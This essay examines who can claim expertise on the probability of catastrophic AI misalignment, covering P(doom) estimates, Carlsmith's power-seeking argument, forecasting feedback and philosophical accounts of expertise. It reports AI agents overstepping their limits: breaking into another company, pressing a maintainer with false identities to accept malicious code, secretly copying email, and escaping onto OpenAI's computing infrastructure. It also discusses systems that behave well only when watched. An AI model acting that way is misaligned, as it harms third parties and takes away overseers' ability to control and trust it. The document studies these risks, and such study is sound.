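# Who counts as an expert on the probability of catastrophic AI misalignment

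## What is being asked, and why no answer comes back

Catastrophic misalignment would occur if an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursued aims its makers did not intend and caused disastrous, possibly irreversible harm to humanity. Most accounts of it involve loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Nobody has seen such an event, but people still estimate its probability, nicknamed "P(doom)". They include engineers who build AI systems, researchers who study alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), philosophers, security specialists and forecasters with proven records.

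Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports the higher figure for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the lower for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median answer of 10%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record on short-run questions) put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there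 really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### The exact question

Each of these numbers is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Two people's credences conflict only if they are about the same claim. Here the claim is that AI systems with aims their makers did not intend will have caused a catastrophe of a certain size by a certain date. If the cause, date or size changes, a person's credence ought to change too, even if they have learnt nothing new.

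A question about AI catastrophe can easily leave the cause vague. In its general question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A catastrophe caused by a terrorist who used an AI system to design a pathogen could fit that wording, even if no system had the wrong aims. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reuses the survey's question word for word, lists malicious use separately from races in which competitors deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Such categories can overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, but an AI system that helps to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly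 belongs under two headings.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are stricter about what they count. They model AI takeovers and leave out accidents and misuse. They add that an AI need not be conscious or hostile to take over; its objectives need only conflict with ours, for instance over energy. Catastrophe from any AI cause includes catastrophe from misalignment, so an estimate for all causes is an upper limit on the estimate for misalignment, and an outsider can learn little more from it.

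Questions and estimates often give no date, and AI Impacts' general question has none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability of extinction at about 50% in an interview without giving a time horizon. It also records that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two estimates cannot be compared with each other or with Hubinger's.

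Estimates also depend on a second date, when powerful AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner collect published arrival dates for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and the dates range from 2027 to 2047. They therefore distinguish p(doom), which typically refers to extinction within this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. Suppose two people both think that catastrophe has a 20% chance if such systems arrive, but one thinks the chance of their arriving this century is 90% and the other thinks it is 25%. Their overall estimates are 18% and 5%, even though they agree on how dangerous the technology is.

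Estimates also depend on how severe an outcome must be to count as catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, irreversible disempowerment) from disasters, however severe, that leave recovery possible. It allows that a permanent loss of human agency could develop without any acute disaster. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030. The forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which are AI systems, put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, according to the economics writer Tim Harford in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). But on the experts' scale, the band below "catastrophic" stopped at a million deaths and $10 billion in losses. Much of the gap may come from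 that threshold, but it is impossible to tell how much because the panels also differ.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Even a fully specified question is too big to think about all at once. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, breaks it into steps and sets 2070 as the cutoff date. The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of gaining power over humans.

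His worry rests on the hypothesis that power will usually help such systems achieve their objectives, whatever those are, so by default they have a reason to seek it. Ordinary technological accidents such as nuclear contamination can be hard to clean up, but a system seeking power could also actively resist efforts to stop it.

| Claim about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's credence, given the claims above it | Product so far |
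|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
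| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on all the earlier claims being true, so multiplying them gives his overall estimate, about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10%.

He asks readers to treat the numbers as rough. The product ranged from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end ones, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. The total also leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people and cases in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. Splitting a question into more steps also tends to lower the product, because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. To check for this, he compressed the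 argument into three claims and again got about 5%, though he concedes that he was used to thinking in six.

The list is useful for judging expertise because different kinds of fact settle its different steps. The first two steps are matters of engineering and commerce. Researchers can measure what a system does and what it costs, and the market will show whether customers want planning agents or get by with collections of specialised tools. Carlsmith gives claim 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because such tools might be enough. New evidence on both steps arrives every year. The Los Angeles Times describes companies that already use agents to do market research and negotiate contracts.

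Claim 3 depends on a technical fact about training methods that is harder to observe. Developers select systems for how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its developers would detect. So a system that behaves well in tests may have the objectives its developers intended, or it may behave well only when it would otherwise be caught, and the claim depends on which explanation is right. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims. One is that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use. Experiments can address this claim, which matters because a system without such awareness would struggle to limit its good behaviour to times when its developers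 are watching.

Claim 4 depends on people as much as machines: how cautious the least cautious developer is, what regulators do, and what rivals feel forced to do. The bar of $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, should come first. His examples include systems that break out of contained environments or gain unauthorised access to resources. The break-in of summer 2026, when a swarm of some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, comes close to that description. It is evidence that claim 4 could come true, though the damage was far below $1 trillion.

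Claim 5, that humans fail to correct the problem, depends on the relative strength of AI systems and the people trying to stop them. A system's skill at hacking matters only relative to the defences of its day, and the same is true of its access to money, computing power, automated factories or weapons. There are precedents in both directions. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, but decades of scientific agreement on climate change have not solved that problem. Knowledge of security, war and government is at least as relevant to this step as knowledge of neural networks. It is also the first step that nobody can observe directly until it happens.

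No measurement will settle claim 6, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach, so the answer depends on what makes a future valuable. Someone who expects the AI systems in charge to build something good will see less of a loss. Carlsmith sees little ground for this optimism, so he gives the claim 95%, but that figure rests on a philosophical judgement.

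### Feedback

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. This gives them feedback, meaning that they learn whether their judgements were right soon enough and clearly enough to improve. Over a few months they also build up a record that others can grade, mainly using calibration and scoring rules. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so it rains on about one in ten of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0 and squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so a lower score is better.

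Suppose Ann gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, Ben gives 1%, and it rains on ten of them. Ann is perfectly calibrated. On a dry day, though, she scores 0.01 and Ben 0.0001, so after the first dry day Ben looks like the better forecaster. The wet days undo him, at 0.98 each against her 0.81, and over the whole period she averages 0.090 to his 0.098. That gap looks slight, but the record behind it is overwhelming: if the days are independent, the sequence is nearly two million times more probable on Ann's figure than on Ben's. (The logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, brings this out better than the Brier score.)

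Now suppose Ann and Ben give the same two figures, 10% and 1%, for the probability of catastrophic misalignment by 2070. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that outcome is 1.1 times as probable on Ben's figure as on Ann's (0.99 against 0.90), so an onlooker who had trusted them equally would now favour Ben by only 52 to 48. If the catastrophe does happen, it favours Ann by ten to one, but there may be no survivors to use that result. Either way, the question resolves only once, decades after the forecasts and after every decision they might have informed.

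Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The same article quotes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers human extinction the most likely outcome. She is right that no single outcome refutes a credence short of certainty, but the same is true of a single rain forecast. Weather forecasters can be tested because they make many forecasts that can be checked against outcomes, and neither Soares nor his critics have a comparable record.

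Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. If governments do regulate AI, Williams's 70% can never be tested, because it applies only if they don't. AI developers have a similar problem testing their own work. Growiec and Prettner, following Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, because no one could correct the mistake once a system had taken control.

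Harford credits the psychologist Philip Tetlock with the usual remedy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. He finds this "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans. Tetlock's newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, therefore also includes questions about smaller losses, down to a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe these losses, which may carry information about larger ones.

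Small losses may be evidence about the chance of large ones, but the link between them is itself disputed. If misaligned systems misbehave clumsily before they misbehave competently, years without serious incidents are reassuring. But Carlsmith argues that more capable systems can better predict which attempts at gaining power humans would detect, so warning shots could become rarer as systems improve, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem.

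## What makes someone an expert, and how an outsider can tell

No result will settle the probability of catastrophic misalignment in time to be useful, so an outsider who wants an estimate has to rely on someone else's. Deciding whom to rely on requires some idea of what an expert is, and philosophers and sociologists have offered several definitions. Four people make good test cases for them: a chess master, a stock picker, an astrologer, and a historian who has spent her career studying the outbreak of the First World War.

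### Definitions and hard cases

On the loosest definition, an expert is anyone whom enough people regard as one, so an astrologer is an expert wherever astrology is popular. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats this definition as dependent on an objective one, because a reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert in the objective sense. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, reports that Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik still tie expert authority to reputation, making it depend on whether the public believes a person to be reliable. Watson objects that the public is not equipped to settle disputes between experts.

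According to Goldman, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, because avoiding a few false beliefs doesn't make someone an expert when nearly everyone else is full of them. He admits that the threshold for "substantial" is vague. Finally, an expert needs the skill to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions.

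*What do experts know* objects to the comparative part by pointing out that a student who has taken college chemistry knows more chemistry than most people but is not a chemistry expert. Requiring a higher rank, say the top 0.01% of the population, would not be enough. The astrologer may well be in the top 0.01% for knowledge of where the planets are, yet she has more false beliefs about how they affect people's lives than someone who has never thought about it. Someone also ranks first on a question that nobody understands, so an alignment researcher could know more about misalignment than 99.99% of people and still be a poor guide to its probability.

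Stock pickers may know a lot about companies' accounts, but they fall short on new questions, such as which shares will beat the market, and those are what their clients pay them to answer. In *How Expert Are the Experts?*, J. Scott Armstrong (1981) concluded from dozens of studies that most of the money spent on expert forecasts, including those of stock analysts, was wasted.

In chess and stock picking, one could judge expertise by performance instead of knowledge. A chess master's rating, for example, summarises the results of many games. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) offers some support for this approach, suggesting that reliably giving true testimony may be enough to make someone an expert. A very modest doctor might doubt her diagnoses too much to know that they are right, but the diagnoses could still be reliable.

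Measured performance can't show whether a historian is right about why a war began, because the war broke out only once. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, such as why the war began, from its secondary questions, which concern the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone with extensive knowledge of only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. According to *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, widespread disagreement threatens claims to know the answers to primary questions but leaves expertise on secondary ones intact. Many people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe are probably experts only in this weak sense. Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99% and LeCun puts it at almost zero, so they cannot both be largely right, but both could know the arguments thoroughly.

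In a later article, Goldman (2018) shifted the emphasis to what experts can do for laypeople with their special knowledge or skill. The historian fits this account because she can tell a student which explanations of the war the documents rule out, even if she cannot prove her own. She still has an advantage over anyone who studies AI catastrophe, because the event she studies happened and left documents, and a newly opened archive can provide evidence against her explanation.

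The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who can only converse in it. Collins spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. When he and a specialist answered the same written questions, most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were the specialist's. Similarly, a philosopher may be able to discuss the training of AI systems competently with engineers without being able to train one.

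| | Has the reputation | Meets Goldman's definition | Contributes to a field | Performs well when measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stock picker | Often | Knows companies, but seldom which shares will do best | Yes | Seldom |
| Astrologer | Among believers | No | Yes, to astrology | No |
| Historian of one war | Yes | Yes, if her account is true | Yes | No test exists |

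People can contribute to a field that is worthless, as astrologers do. The distinction between contributing to a field and being able to converse with its experts is also hard to apply to a question that crosses several fields. A machine-learning engineer contributes to the field relevant to Carlsmith's claim 3, about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power. On claim 5, about whether humans would fail to regain control, the same engineer can at best converse with people who know about security and government. Probably nobody contributes to every field that the question involves.

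### Information and judgement

Philosophers who work with credences often define an expert by what you should do when you learn her opinion. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that shows, to your complete surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. You know nothing about hurricanes, so the sensible reaction is to make 30% your own credence. As a formula:

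P(A | the expert's credence in A is x) = x

Here P is your own credence, A is the claim, and the vertical bar means "given that". You adopt the expert's credence, whatever it turns out to be. Roussos points out that this definition does not help anyone identify the experts. He also explains that the policy makes sense for weather because a calibrated forecaster's probability is the best one available. Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, but you will usually still do better by treating them as if they were than by relying on your own ignorance. This kind of calibration does not help with events that happen only once, so anyone who defers to experts on misalignment needs a different reason.

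The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, separates two such reasons. A "database expert" has more information than you. An "analyst expert" is better than you at judging what a given body of information supports. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes a similar division between deferring to an adviser's information and deferring to her judgement, and shows how each can fail. A weather forecaster who is dead drunk may have all the data but interpret it badly. A sober one may have excellent judgement but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives a 5% chance of rain, you should not adopt that figure. You should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding:

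P(A | the expert's credences are Q) = Q(A | your extra information)

The simple formula therefore applies to a database expert if she knows everything relevant that you know, and more, and reasons from it at least as well as you would. It applies to an analyst expert if she has all your information and better judgement. If you know something she does not, only the amended version applies.

An engineer at an AI company who has seen unpublished test results is a database expert. An outsider who doubts her judgement about politics would rather have the results than her probability. A philosopher who has spent years on the arguments, using only public papers, can be at most an analyst expert. Suppose he puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, then learns that a system recently broke out of its test environment and raises his estimate to 8%. An outsider who trusts his judgement and already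 knew about the incident should adopt 8%.

Much of the disagreement about misalignment seems to come from differences in judgement, since Yampolskiy and LeCun can read the same papers and still give estimates of the probability of catastrophe that are nearly 100 percentage points apart. If so, sharing more information will not close the gap, and an outsider will find it harder to check who has good judgement than who has seen which evidence.

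Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. An outsider may likewise accept an adviser's estimate of 5% or 30% but decide at 99% that the adviser is unreliable, in which case the outsider is relying partly on their own view of what is plausible. The formula also fails with two advisers. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* shows that someone who applies it to both, and takes a weighted average when they disagree, violates the laws of probability.

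### What an outsider can check

Goldman's main concern is a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to decide who is right. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice can have reasons to think that someone has good reasons for a claim, without knowing what those good reasons are. He lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to judge this.

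The most obvious evidence of expertise is the arguments themselves. A novice can check some of an expert's statements (the "exoteric" ones) but not many others (the "esoteric" ones). The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one speaker answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence that the first speaker knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

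Outsiders can do more of this kind of checking in the AI debate than in many technical disputes. An ordinary reader can form a view on whether firms will want AI agents or how governments react to accidents, though not on how hard it is to train a system that will not seek power. It also helps to ask which claim in Carlsmith's argument a sceptic rejects. A sceptic who thinks collections of specialised tools will satisfy the market is rejecting claim 2 for a reason others can examine, while one who only calls the idea science fiction offers no such reason. But both sides have had years to prepare their replies, so a debate between well-informed opponents will rarely have the clear winner that Goldman imagines.

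A novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows with probability theory when this works. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that two people, X and Y, both believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is how much more probable it is if H is true than if H is false:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

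Y's agreement with X adds evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. It adds nothing if Y follows X blindly, or follows X 40% of the time whether or not X is right. Suppose each researcher is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Agreement among ten who reached their views independently would favour H by 1,024 to 1, while agreement among one researcher and nine blind followers would favour it by 2 to 1.

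The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts formed their views independently unless we have evidence that they didn't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their ideas from the same person. This is a problem in the AI debate. Growiec and Prettner took the argument about the first critical try from Soares and Yudkowsky, so their agreement on it is weak evidence unless they tested it themselves. Their economic modelling may be more independent. Agreement among sceptics who share an employer or a teacher has the same weakness, and on either side a selection effect may influence who enters the field. Even a fair count of experts would settle little, because Goldman thinks numbers are most useful when nearly everyone agrees, and experts on AI risk don't.

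His third source is appraisal by other experts, including formal credentials. He regards it as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners think are fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can build systems that work, but no institution certifies people to estimate the probability of an AI takeover, and it is hard to see who the examiners would be. The highest honours don't settle the matter either, since LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the danger far more seriously than he does.

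Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap may arise because companies choose to sponsor research on their more promising drugs. AI company employees stand to gain if the public thinks their products are safe, while safety organisations raise money from people who think AI is unsafe. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% may seem more credible because he works for Anthropic, whose products are part of what worries him. But he also leads alignment research there, which matters more if the danger is great, so he has interests on both sides. Goldman is more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement within the field then hides them. For example, a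 research community might routinely exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and a novice would struggle to notice.

Goldman's last source of evidence, and perhaps the best, is the track record. Predicting whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 takes astronomy, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and turns out to be right, a novice can infer that they have special knowledge without acquiring any of it. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when engineers landed a spacecraft on the moon by finding a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that would not. Once a few people have proved themselves, novices can also have reason to trust those they train or vouch for.

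Nobody has proved themselves at estimating the probability of catastrophic misalignment, so this chain of trust has no starting point. Some forecasters have track records on nearby questions, such as when AI systems would acquire a particular ability. How much we can infer from those records about their skill on the main question depends on how similar the required skills are, and on whether the forecasters had the conditions in which people learn from feedback.

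### Fields in which only experts can recognise experts

Track records help only if a novice can recognise success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can judge its results. Planes rarely crash, so a passenger has reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give each other. He calls a field "subtle" if only experts can tell good results from bad ones. Number theory is probably subtle, since a novice cannot distinguish a good proof from nonsense that looks like one.

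Outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious field depends on it. Few people can check particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, where only experts can identify other experts. His likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. He calls near-islands cognitive swamps, and suggests that high-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

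The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless, because the people who need it cannot identify the experts and those who can identify them do not need it. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. If an adviser keeps giving you arguments that you had not thought of, and you keep finding them better than your own, you have reason to think that she knows more than you do. But you are using your own judgement to assess her arguments, so if it is badly wrong, you will choose advisers who share your errors and make you more confident in those errors. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber, and it can trap diligent, honest people. Opposing sides will also disagree about who the experts are, so they cannot use experts to settle their dispute.

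Some parts of the misalignment question are clearly not cognitive islands, Nguyen's term for fields where only experts can recognize other experts. Anyone can see that AI systems work, so machine learning is what Nguyen calls an obvious field, and researchers can run experiments on whether a system knows when it is in training. At the other extreme, Carlsmith's claim 6 is about what makes a future valuable, which is a moral question.

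The overall probability of catastrophe is subtle, since novices have no way to test an estimate of it. It is also isolated, because the field it draws on doesn't rely on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so a working reactor is evidence that the physics is right. Estimates of catastrophe rely on machine learning, but nobody needs a correct estimate to build a chatbot, which would work equally well whether the right figure were 1% or 50%. The success of machine learning is therefore evidence for some of the facts that go into an estimate, but not for the estimate itself.

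Alignment research has a better link to results that outsiders can check, because companies use some of its methods to make their products follow instructions, and customers can see whether the products do. But customers cannot tell whether a product that follows instructions has the aims its developers intended, which is the uncertainty behind Carlsmith's claim 3 and much of what the experts disagree about.

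That creates a real danger of an echo chamber. Someone who finds Soares's arguments compelling will notice that he keeps raising good points they had missed. Someone who finds them silly may have the same experience with LeCun. Both would be choosing advisers the way Nguyen says partial experts can, and both would become more confident. A government that appointed a panel to estimate the risk would have a similar problem, because its choice of members would largely determine the estimate.

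Listening to everyone equally may not solve this. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people do not filter whom they listen to. This helped true beliefs to spread only if more confident people were also more often correct. Otherwise, it favoured whichever beliefs were already entrenched. A more promising safeguard is to choose advisers by their record on the parts of the question with answers that can be checked, before learning what probability of catastrophe they give.

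## Arguments that nobody is an expert on this question

Choosing advisers by their record on the checkable parts of the question helps only if some people judge the uncheckable parts better than others do. Four arguments cast doubt on that, based on how people acquire good judgement, what could justify a probability, how widely the published probabilities differ, and how many disciplines the question crosses. People who use these arguments tend to say that nobody is an expert on the question, but the arguments don't all support the same conclusion.

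### Missing feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) largely agree about when to trust an expert's intuition, although they came to the subject from opposite directions. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israel Defense Forces, and he stayed confident in his judgement even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and needed no other. Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as a kind of recognition, so it works only where there are patterns to recognise and the expert has had a chance to learn them.

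Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The babies showed early signs, which the nurses had learned to recognize from seeing many sick babies. A trader's hunch about a share deserves less trust, because the share's price would already reflect any public information that predicted its future.

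Applied to catastrophic misalignment, the argument is:

1. People develop skilled judgement only where reliable cues precede the outcomes, and where they practise for a long time with rapid, unequivocal feedback.
2. The question of catastrophic misalignment supplies neither the cues nor the feedback.
3. So nobody has skilled judgement about its probability.

Comparisons between occupations support the link between feedback and skill. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that how well experts judge depends on the task as well as the person. Its good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Its poor performers included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they do some of their tasks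 well and others badly. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, similarly argues that experience builds expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task.

Shanteau also compared the tasks themselves. On most of the features he picked out, the misalignment question resembles the tasks that experts do badly.

| Feature of the task | Where experts do well | Where experts do badly | Catastrophic misalignment |
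|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Things | Behaviour | Behaviour, of AI systems and of people |
| Whether it changes | Little | A lot | AI systems change every few months |
| Repetition | Many similar cases | Unique cases | One case, which has not happened |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable | Available for some steps |
| Splitting the problem into parts | Possible | Impossible | Partly possible, as in Carlsmith's six claims |

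Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting has practically no valid cues. They rely on Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. They say the specialists failed because the task was impossible. To illustrate this, they ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Judging Carlsmith's claims 4 and 5 involves some tasks that look similar, such as predicting how rival developers and governments will behave over several decades.

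But these conditions apply to intuition, answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without feedback on that eclipse, because she calculates it from a theory. Someone might similarly estimate the probability of catastrophe by explicit argument.

In practice, the published estimates rely on intuition too. Carlsmith argues at length about why it may be hard to build systems that do not seek power, but he does not calculate his 40% from that discussion. He had to choose a number that seemed to fit, which is why his total could vary with his mood. Kahneman and Klein describe one way this can go wrong, when people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. People who are told that a student read fluently at the age of four and asked to guess her final grades tend to pick grades about as impressive as reading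 at four, though the two are only weakly related. Someone estimating the chance of an AI takeover might similarly report how coherent the story sounds, and there is no equivalent of the student's transcript to show that the estimate is bad.

### The incidents of 2026

Experts on this question do get some feedback, because AI agents repeatedly did things in 2026 that nobody had authorised. The most serious case so far is the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of third parties, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026). By May, the database of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, held 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intent, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* (2026).

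Britain's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in July. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

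The incidents provide feedback on Carlsmith's claim 4, since they resemble the warning shots he expected before a catastrophe. Anyone who thought agents would stay within their instructions unless a hacker redirected them was wrong.

However, these incidents are much worse for training judgement than the feedback a nurse gets. The feedback from them can be slow. In September, Anthropic found an incident that dated from January. It can also be hard to interpret. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), the company suspected a side effect of training but was not certain.

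The incidents also don't give a rate of failure. The British testers deliberately gave their agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary products. METR's 44 cases can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many times agents worked without incident.

The cause also matters, because not every unauthorised action comes from wrong aims. An agent that breaks into a website to finish a research task may be pursuing its assigned aim by forbidden means. Its makers may have wanted it to find the answer within the rules, while it learned only to find the answer, which would be a small case of misalignment. Or its instructions may have been poor. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that much apparent autonomy is agents filling gaps that humans left. One incident in Mint's account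 fits this explanation. A reviewer's AI agent accepted $600 for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address, and he later realised that he had set its permission to "Always".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the incidents "loss of control events" and says that the escaped agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI regained control, however. Carlsmith's claim 5 is about failures that people cannot correct, so a list of incidents that people discovered and dealt with cannot include one. The list does show how often people succeeded in dealing with incidents, but only those involving today's systems.

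How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely they were if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone initially gives catastrophe a 5% chance. If the incidents were 1.5 times as likely, that person should raise the estimate to about 7%. If they were ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 34%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and people disagree about whether anyone has the judgement needed to estimate it.

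Kahneman and Klein expect experts to be good at some of their tasks and bad at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People who study AI incidents may likewise learn to predict which agents will overstep their limits in tests, but not whether humans will ever be unable to stop them. Success at the first task could make them overconfident about the second.

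### No method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from what a forecaster could say to a sceptic. The argument of Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, has roughly this structure:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability by past frequencies, by a theory, or by personal judgement.
2. No past events are similar enough to AI catastrophe to supply a frequency.
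3. No theory yields the probability.
4. Personal judgement has to draw on past cases or theory, so without them it is a guess.
5. So the published probabilities of AI catastrophe are guesses.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, the set of earlier cases to count. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set might change its estimate by about 20%. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose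 control of it.

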